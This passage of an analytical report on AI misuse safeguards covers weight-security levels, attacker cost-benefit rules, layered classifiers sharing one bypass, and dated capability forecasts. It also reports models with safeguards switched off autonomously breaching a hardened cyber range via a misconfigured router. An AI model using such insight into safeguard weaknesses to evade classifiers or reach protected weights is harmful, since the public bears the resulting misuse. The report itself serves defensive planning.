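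Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues find that it still falls short of SL5, partly because commercial chips aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access to the hardware.

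The remaining measures concern people, buildings and suppliers. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher tier, and requires two people to authorise critical operations. The buildings follow the US government's rules for its most secret intelligence work, and the company checks components before installing them. RAND also calls for independent layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to expose the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

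RAND warns that extra spending on one type of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a company has three independent weak points, with yearly chances of theft of 1, 1 and 20 per cent, the total chance is 21.6 per cent. Removing the first two risks altogether would only reduce it to 20 per cent.

### Why a security level wears out

A company can keep the same defences and still become less secure, because better models change who attacks it and how well they do it.

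As a model becomes more capable, better-funded attackers will find its weights worth stealing. As a rough rule, an attacker will try if p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the attacker and c is the cost of the operation. By this rule, an agency that must spend $10 million for a 10 per cent chance of success will not try until the weights are worth more than $100 million to it. Even if success is certain, a top-priority operation costing $1 billion makes sense only if the weights are worth more than $1 billion.

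States don't decide by money alone, and the rule probably predicts that they will try to steal the weights later than they actually would. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays much less for each additional operation than an outsider's estimate of the full cost suggests. The formula should use this lower cost, which would make it predict an earlier attempt.

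AI also makes intrusion easier for everybody. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July, Nevo expects AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term. He thinks that models able to break into a whole business network, even when the person directing them has no skill, could spread within a year. The interview took place the same week that an AI model was reported to have hacked an outside company on its own. Some models had already completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step practice attack.

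AI assistance blurs the distinctions between RAND's classes of attacker. An SL3 attack needs about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. If AI did most of their work, a group with $100,000 might manage the same operation, and far more groups have that much money. A company at SL2 would then face SL3 attacks from people it had classed as opportunists.

The developer has access to its best model before anyone else does, and can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its systems while attackers rely on older models. This gives it an advantage, but Nevo argues in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly because they have to test and approve them and then install them on critical systems, while attackers can start using them immediately.

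The value of the weights depends on the developer's own model, but attackers can use any model they can get to help steal them. A developer's security can therefore become inadequate even if it has released nothing new for a year, because somebody else has published a model that is good at hacking.

### Locating the limit

To find the capability limit of a security level, an analyst takes each class of attacker and multiplies the yearly chance that it steals the weights by the harm that would follow. The sum over all classes is the expected harm from theft:

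W(x) = q₁(x) × h₁(x) + q₂(x) × h₂(x) + …

Here x is capability, q is the chance of theft by one class and h is the harm if that class succeeds. The level is adequate as long as W(x) ≤ S. h has to include all the harm done until the stolen copy stops mattering, because the developer can't take the copy back.

The invented example below uses a standard of 50 expected deaths a year and a company at SL3. Each new generation of the company's model doubles both the harm a thief could do and the value of the weights to a state agency, which rises from $60 million in generation 1 to $120 million in generation 2. An attempt at theft would cost the agency $10 million and have a 10 per cent chance of success, so the agency starts trying when the weights are worth more than $100 million. Criminals and amateurs try every year.

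| Attackers | Chance of theft, generation 1 | Deaths if they succeed | Expected deaths | Chance of theft, generation 2 | Deaths if they succeed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunists | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 4,000 | 4 |
| Criminals and insiders | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| State agencies | 0 | 500 | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | 12 | | | 124 |

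The company was well within its standard with generation 1 but is far outside it with generation 2, so SL3 is adequate only through generation 1. Without the state agencies, the total would have been 24 in generation 2 and 48 in generation 3, and SL3 would have lasted two generations longer. This safeguard typically fails suddenly because the risk of theft can jump when a new class of attacker becomes interested, whereas the risk from a classifier tends to rise smoothly with capability.

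Amateurs do the most harm per theft in this example because they are the most likely to post the weights online, where anyone can use them. A state agency would rather keep the weights to itself. The best-funded attackers are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, and an analyst should estimate the harm for each class of attacker separately.

Suppose the company moves to SL4, which makes every class of attacker a tenth as likely to succeed. An attempt costing the agency $10 million now has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the agency will not try until the weights are worth $1 billion. They reach that value in generation 6, and expected deaths jump from 19 a year to 198. SL4 is therefore adequate only through generation 5. In this example, better security both stops attacks and deters attackers from trying, and deterrence has the larger effect.

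Easier intrusion reverses much of this gain. If AI doubles every attacker's chance of success with each generation, SL4 fails at generation 4 instead of 6, and its limit drops from 5 to 3. If the agency can mount an operation for $1 million because it already has the tools, SL3 fails at generation 1, where it had seemed to have a comfortable margin, and SL4's limit is generation 4.

Nobody has good figures for any of these inputs. States don't publish their success rates, and national security interviewees told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced attacks never become public, so a count of known thefts would be too low. Analysts can estimate with more confidence the order in which different attackers will start trying to steal a model. A defensible limit for a security level might read "adequate until a state would see a strategic advantage in having this model".

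### Which level for which capability

RAND's security levels match protective measures to types of attackers. RAND deliberately leaves it to companies and outside experts to decide how capable a model must be to attract a given attacker, and therefore which level it needs.

| Who | Capability | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, framework of early 2025 | Substantially increases people's ability to cause a mass-casualty event | SL2 |
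| Anthropic, from May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, which does not have to stop sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Makes biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely and frequent | No specific measures, according to Nevo |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry in 2026 | Replaces a rare specialist in the design of new weapons | Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to misuse stolen weights |
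| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | Comes close to fully automating AI research | SL5 |

The first and third rows describe the companies' positions when Nevo criticised them in 2025. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in 2026.

RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, while the similarly named ASL-3 leaves out the most sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 is somewhat weaker in that respect.

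Nevo's strong complaint about Google DeepMind was that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. A model that makes mass killing easier is most useful to people who want to kill many people but lack the skill. Some of them could belong to a terrorist organisation, and RAND puts such organisations one class above the attackers that SL2 should stop.

The higher requirement for automated research makes sense because states would have more reason to steal those models. A state with its own virologists gains little from a model that helps beginners with known diseases, but Thiergart and colleagues argue that states would have strong incentives to steal a model that can improve AI by itself, or to stop a rival from having one. Dean also ties security to research ability, forecasting that American companies would start hardening their security towards SL3 in 2026, once their models could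 speed up AI research and their lead over Chinese companies became worth protecting.

The security a model needs therefore depends on who would gain from having it, not on its most frightening capability. A developer that works through its tiers one harm at a time can miss this, because a general improvement in research or coding may make the model attractive to a state before it crosses any biological threshold.

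### What outsiders know about the levels reached

The companies don't publish their level, and a detailed account would help attackers. The two estimates here are informed guesses. In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights, which made insiders hard to stop. He thought Google might be at SL3. The speaker in *Security*, who leads the work on the SL5 draft, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps some work on SL4.

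A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither AI data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to prevent a state from stealing model weights. Dean polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than average, but they also know more about the defences.

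One reason for the uncertainty is that there have been few suitable standards for judging a company's security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard written for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares the standards in common use and finds that they weren't designed with AI training in mind.

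American officials started work on AI data centre security in 2026. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security guidance that US federal agencies follow, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for comment. The draft analyses threats to the data centres and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. If companies adopt such standards, outside auditors could check their security claims. Until then, an analyst who uses a company's security level in an estimate should assume a range, such as SL2 to SL3, and check whether the capability limit changes much across that range.

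### How long the higher levels take

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that it would probably require help from the national security community, and that some of the work might take years. A year later, Nevo still thought the United States was years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and he proposed a two-to-three-year national effort. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to switch to SL5 within six months.

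Dean's scenario is faster. It takes about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, but only if the government treats the job as a top priority. In his polls, security professionals tended to agree it would take more than six months even with that level of support.

The slowest security measures to put in place are physical. Chip makers need years to add security features to a new design, and Thiergart and colleagues say that customers can't influence the design after the fact. Secure buildings and a thoroughly vetted workforce also take a long time. RAND advises companies that must climb several security levels in a few years to start the slow measures for the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

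*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models. RAND says companies could build them with proven technology, which changes the 2024 finding, but only for some uses. The facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. They wouldn't be suitable for serving millions of customers, or for research and training, which require frequent changes. RAND also says detailed designs and prototypes are still needed, so the technology exists but the facilities aren't ready to use.

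### Can one developer do it, and afford it?

Many people in the field doubt that a private company can reach the top levels alone. Respondents in Dean's polls agreed that companies would probably need government help. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the government to own them and run them jointly with companies.

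A company that could protect its weights from a hostile state might still choose not to. Nevo gives two reasons. If a state steals or tampers with a model, most of the damage falls on other people, so the company has too little incentive to prevent it. And a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't may fall behind them. The measures that most harm productivity and working culture were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. It is unclear how much harm they do. Lahav and Nevo had done some preliminary analysis but called for much more thorough work.

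The main reply to the objection about competition is that a company can prepare for SL5 without operating at SL5. It can order the chips, design the buildings and train the staff now, then work under the restrictions only when a model needs the protection. Both Nevo and the SL5 Task Force recommend this, and it answers much of the objection, since most of the lost productivity comes from the restrictions. But it works only if the company switches in time. A company that waits until its tests show that a model needs SL5 will have finished training that model under weaker protection, and switching may take another six months. Switching would not undo a theft of the weights during those months. Nevo suggests keeping such models in secure government facilities in an emergency, and RAND's design would suit that purpose.

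Isolation may also cost less at the capability level where it matters most. Thiergart and colleagues argue that when a model can do AI research by itself, the company earns more from using it internally than from selling access. An isolated network blocks customers but not the company's own experiments. The argument is plausible, but the company would still lose income, and its researchers would have to work under rules that most of them have never experienced.

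Governments could remove much of the competitive problem by imposing the same requirements on every leading developer. In a separate report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries get companies to follow security rules. It found that such a system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. The first drafts of SL3 and SL5 standards would supply some of the requirements. Rules in one country don't bind developers in another, but a country still benefits from protecting its own models against theft, because poor security gives its rivals both the models and the lead.

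A developer that can't raise its security in time can still postpone the model. According to Mathur's report, Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 to meet stricter safety and security standards before training its next generation of models. A developer can also finish a model and store the weights offline until better protection is ready, which prevents the company from using the model but leaves very little for a thief to reach. Developers will be most tempted to skip this step for a model that could speed up their own research, which is also the model that a state would most like to steal.

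## Combining the limits and turning them into dates

A developer with separate capability limits for its classifiers, account checks and weight security still needs a single limit for each kind of harm. It can't average the separate limits, because an attacker needs only one way in.

The safeguards have to be sorted by the route an attacker uses to get a model's help. The three main routes are the developer's own service, a stolen copy of the model's weights, and another developer's open-weight model. On the service route, an attacker has to beat refusal training, classifiers and account checks, so the chances of each safeguard failing multiply. The risks from different routes add, because an attacker needs only one of them to work.

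### Adding the routes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard is 50 expected deaths a year and the risk on every route doubles with each generation of models.

| Generation | Developer's service | Stolen weights | Open models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 88 |

The safeguards are adequate through generation 3. On a continuous scale, the total reaches 50 at generation 3.18. The service route alone would reach 50 at 3.64, stolen weights at 5.64 and open models at 6.64. The service route therefore mostly determines the combined limit, and the other two lower it by 0.46 generations. Three routes growing at the same pace can put the combined limit at most 1.58 generations (log2 of 3) below the earliest single-route limit, which happens when all three would fail at the same level.

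This affects where a developer should spend its money. Eliminating the risk of theft would be enormously expensive and would raise the combined limit only from 3.18 to 3.47. Halving the harm that gets through the service would raise it to 3.84. Cutting that harm to a tenth would raise the service route's own limit by 3.3 generations, but the combined limit would reach only 4.72, because theft would then be the first route to fail. A second tenfold cut would add only 0.3 to the combined limit.

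Attackers also switch to other routes. The first tenfold cut would prevent 7.2 deaths in generation 1 if none of them switched. If a quarter of those deaths happen anyway because attackers move to an open model, the combined limit falls from 4.72 to 4.16.

### Layers with the same weakness

The 8 deaths on the service route in generation 1 could come from a model that would contribute to 8,000 deaths without safeguards, protected by three layers that each let through a tenth of the harm. That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If one attacker in 500 has a trick that defeats all three, such as a disguise that gets past the model and both its classifiers, about 0.3 per cent of the harm gets through instead of 0.1 per cent. Deaths on this route then rise to 24, and the combined limit drops from 3.18 to 1.89.

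Adding a fourth layer doesn't help much. If it also lets through a tenth and fails independently of the others, it raises the limit from 3.18 to 4.72. If the same trick gets past it too, the limit rises from 1.89 to 2.34, and adding more layers with that weakness can't raise it above 2.40. The developer would do better with a layer that fails for a different reason, such as an identity check.

### Distance divided by speed

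Once there is a limit, the conversion to a date is simple:

time left = (L − x) / g

Here x is the capability of the newest model, L is the limit and g is the growth in capability per year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. If a safeguard's limit is 10 points above the newest model, the time left at that rate is 10/15 of a year, or 8 months.

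At a growth rate of 15 points a year, an error of 5 points in the limit moves the date by 4 months. An error of 3 points a year in the growth rate moves it by about 10 × 3/15² of a year, or 1.6 months. If the errors are independent and of these sizes, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 1.6²), or about 4.3 months, so the estimate is 8 months, give or take 4.3.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the limit. Even if forecasters agreed perfectly about the growth rate, the error would shrink only from 4.3 months to 4. Arguments about AI timelines are mostly about the growth rate, but for a safeguard this close to its limit, paying skilled people to attack it and locate the limit more precisely is more useful. With these figures, the growth rate becomes the larger source of error only when the limit is more than 25 points away.

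The 4.3-month margin also makes the range look more symmetrical than it is. The developer has 3.3 months if both errors are unfavorable, with the limit 5 points away and growth at 18 points a year, and 15 months if both are favorable.

The faster capability grows, the less an error in the limit shifts the projected date. If two analysts put the limit 10 points apart, their dates differ by 16 months when capability grows by 7.5 points a year, and by 4 months when it grows by 30. But faster growth also leaves the developer less time to react. If the limit is 10 points away, the developer has 16 months at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one.

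### Starting in time

Suppose the stronger safeguard takes 12 months to build (its lead time). If the current safeguard will stop being adequate in 8 months, work on the stronger one should have begun 4 months ago.

The same rule is easier to apply to a new model in index points. Capability rises by 15 points in 12 months, so work has to begin when the newest model is 15 points below the limit. If the growth forecast changes, this starting point moves but the limit does not. At 30 points a year, the developer would have to start 30 points below the limit. At 15 points a year, a margin for a 5-point error in the limit moves the start to 20 points below it.

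If the errors follow a normal curve, a developer that starts today has about an 18 per cent chance of finishing before the limit. If it can't finish in time, it can still delay its next model, but that doesn't help against a competitor's open model or the theft of a model it has already trained.

Dutch water managers have the same problem over much longer periods. In 2020, Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers examined what would happen if Antarctic ice melted unusually fast. Large coastal works take around 30 years to plan and build, but a measure might work for only 10, so planners would have to start on the next one before finishing the current one. In the fast scenario, Rotterdam's Maeslant barrier might need replacing by about 2060. That would require a decision by about 2030, when scientists may still not know how fast the ice will melt. The replacement would be meant to last one or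 two centuries.

The Dutch team also found that the speed of sea level rise affects the choice of measures as well as their timing. If the sea rises fast enough, some measures last so briefly that it is better to skip them and build for a much larger rise at once. This differs from the early promise of the tipping-point method, which was that new projections would only change the dates.

At the current pace, a safeguard that raises the limit by 10 points lasts 8 months. If each one takes a year to build, a developer relying on such safeguards has to start a new one every 8 months and will always have one or two under construction. A safeguard that raises the limit by 30 points would last two years. The Dutch keep some flexibility in their sea defences by pumping sand onto beaches, which they can plan within a few years and adjust as they go. The nearest equivalent for AI is retraining a classifier.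 A secure data centre is more like a storm barrier, and a company at SL3 may do best to build straight for SL5 if SL4 would be out of date soon after it was finished.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI finds that growth in the general index nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, it estimates growth from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Growth was 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Using 14 instead of 15 changes the 8-month estimate by only about two weeks.

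The starting point is less certain than the rate. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the index, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of three points in either direction would move a projected date by about two and a half months. Epoch also refits the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Recording a limit as "10 points above Fable 5" is therefore safer than recording it as "172.5".

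A November report by METR on Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Doubling the pace from 15 to 30 points a year would cut the time left from 8 months to 4. At the ends of the interval, it would be 6.2 or 2.7 months.

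Both findings may be right. Epoch's index mostly covers released models, while METR also saw Anthropic's internal ones, and thezvi says the faster pace is hard to see without the internal models. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how long the pace might last.

Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled about every four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this rate depends on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR had used the average time of the people who succeeded and treated it as exact. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, the estimated length of tasks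 that models can complete could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would make the date at which models reach a given task length nearly 5 months earlier or later.

That error affects both figures and cancels out if the limit is "four times the horizon of today's best model", measured on the same tasks, but not if the limit comes from the time a human team needs for a real intrusion. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

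Another problem is that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend fitted to the years when models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range could overestimate later progress. For longer tasks the relationship is close to linear, so this is less of a problem when extrapolating from recent models.

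OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks needing four to eight hours. With METR's simplified curve, and 3 and 6 hours as typical lengths, those figures imply that the 50 per cent horizon grew from 54 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every 5 months, which is close to METR's pace. On the same assumptions, the 80 per cent horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 17, doubling about every 19 months.

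The second of those rates is a rough guess, because a horizon of 13 minutes is far outside the range of the tasks. But it is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found may not extend beyond programming and mathematics.

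The growth rate depends on how reliable the model has to be. On OpenAI's figures, the 50 per cent horizon, the relevant measure for hacking, is growing fast, while the 80 per cent horizon, the relevant measure for laboratory work, is growing slowly.

The most striking news since October is about cyberattacks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, got through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest practice network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time. Unlike the practice network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, which simulated a weakly defended company, Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted way in.

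According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were told only to take over the Windows systems in the research part of a company network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A misconfigured router unintentionally let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, nobody was defending it, and one important Windows protection was off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

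The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a floor and sees no sign that the acceleration since April will slow. But a jump from no successes to all successes shows only that the difficulty of the range lies between the abilities of two models released about two months apart, so it doesn't give a growth rate.

### One safeguard, several dates

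The table applies these rates to the same hypothetical safeguard. Its limit is 10 points away on the Epoch index, or two doublings of task length (for example, from 40 hours to 160). The stronger safeguard takes 12 months to build. In the last row, the limit is instead the level at which a model without safeguards can solve Zero Energy.

| Measure and growth rate | Time left | When work should start |
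|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, 14 points a year | 8.6 months | 3.4 months ago |
| Epoch index, 15 points a year | 8 months | 4 months ago |
| Epoch index, 30 points a year (twice as fast) | 4 months | 8 months ago |
| Task length, doubling every 4 months | 8 months | 4 months ago |
| Real research tasks, 50 per cent success | 10 months | 2 months ago |
| Real research tasks, 80 per cent success | 37 months | In 25 months |
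| Zero Energy | None since September 2026, at the latest | At least 15 months ago |

The dates range from last September to three years from now, but six of the seven rows imply that the developer should start immediately, so it doesn't have to settle which of the six is right. The exception is the 80 per cent row. A developer worried about biological misuse could argue that this is the relevant level of reliability, and that starting now means paying for a safeguard two years early. The argument is weak because that rate comes from software research and from an extrapolation well outside the data. A new laboratory trial would be a better basis for waiting.

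The routes also follow different timelines. The service route depends on released models, while theft can also involve models the developer has trained but not released. Open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and AISI estimated that lag at four to seven months for hacking.

Suppose growth is 15 points a year on every route. The classifier's limit is 10 points above the newest released model, so the service route will reach it in 8 months. The weight security's limit is 20 points above the newest released model, but the developer's internal model is already 5 points ahead, so it will reach that limit in 12 months. Without safeguards, models stop meeting the risk standard at 2 points below the newest released model. The closed frontier passed that level about 1.6 months ago, and open models trail it by 4 to 7 months, so they will pass the same level in 2.4 to 5.4 months.

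The open route fails first, while the developer's own safeguards remain adequate for months longer. That time is best used for adaptation outside the company. If the internal models are improving at 30 points a year, theft reaches its limit in 6 months instead of 12, also before the classifier does.

### When the measure has run out

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the test was originally expected to remain unsolved until next year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. METR has had similar trouble with its task collection, and Kinniment and colleagues concede in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

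A perfect score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure. If a limit lies near the top of the test, a developer whose model gets a perfect score doesn't know x and can't use the formula. A cautious developer would assume the model has passed the limit until a harder test shows otherwise. Waiting for the harder test before acting would mean requiring proof that the model has passed the limit, at the time when capability is rising fastest.

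One way to recover some of the scale is to record how much time and money success takes. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Their success rates were the same, but an attacker with $1,000 could afford two typical runs with the older model and five with the newer one. Cost and time can keep falling long after the success rate has reached 100 per cent, and both affect how many people could carry out an attack.

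Evaluators can also make the same test harder in stages. Based on AISI's caveats, they could, for example, fix the router, switch the missing protection back on and add human defenders. Each stage gives a point between "solved" and "not solved", and adding one takes much less work than spending five months building a new network. Running older models on the new stages too would show how the old and new scales relate.

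If no direct measure is available, an analyst can use a general capability index to estimate how far models have advanced since the last good measurement. Suppose a model that scored 155 on the index was clearly below the cyber limit, and the newest model scores 167. The 12-point gain represents nearly ten months of progress at the usual rate, and the analyst has to judge whether hacking ability could have improved enough over that period to cross the limit. This judgment is weak evidence that a safeguard is still adequate, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding to test again.

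OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before its developer trains it further to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity has no obvious ceiling, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes developers will use it to set shared safety standards. But it has a serious flaw for dating a safeguard's limit, because it leaves out gains from later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had similar perplexity, but GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the Epoch index, and nearly all of that gain came from later training. A developer relying on perplexity would have concluded that its safeguards were hardly any closer to their limit. Scores also vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into pieces,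 which makes different companies' models hard to compare.

Uncertainty about the limit also makes it harder for developers to act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for the disaster, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Companies that can each defend a different date for the same limit have a similar excuse to wait for one another.

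If companies filed their safeguard plans in the public register that Mengesha proposes, they would find it harder to excuse waiting. In these plans, a test result is a better trigger than a date. A company could commit to start building the next cyber safeguard when any model solves Zero Energy with the router fixed, and to restrict access when a model solves it against human defenders. It can choose those tests now, before it knows which of its models will pass them or how much a delay would cost.
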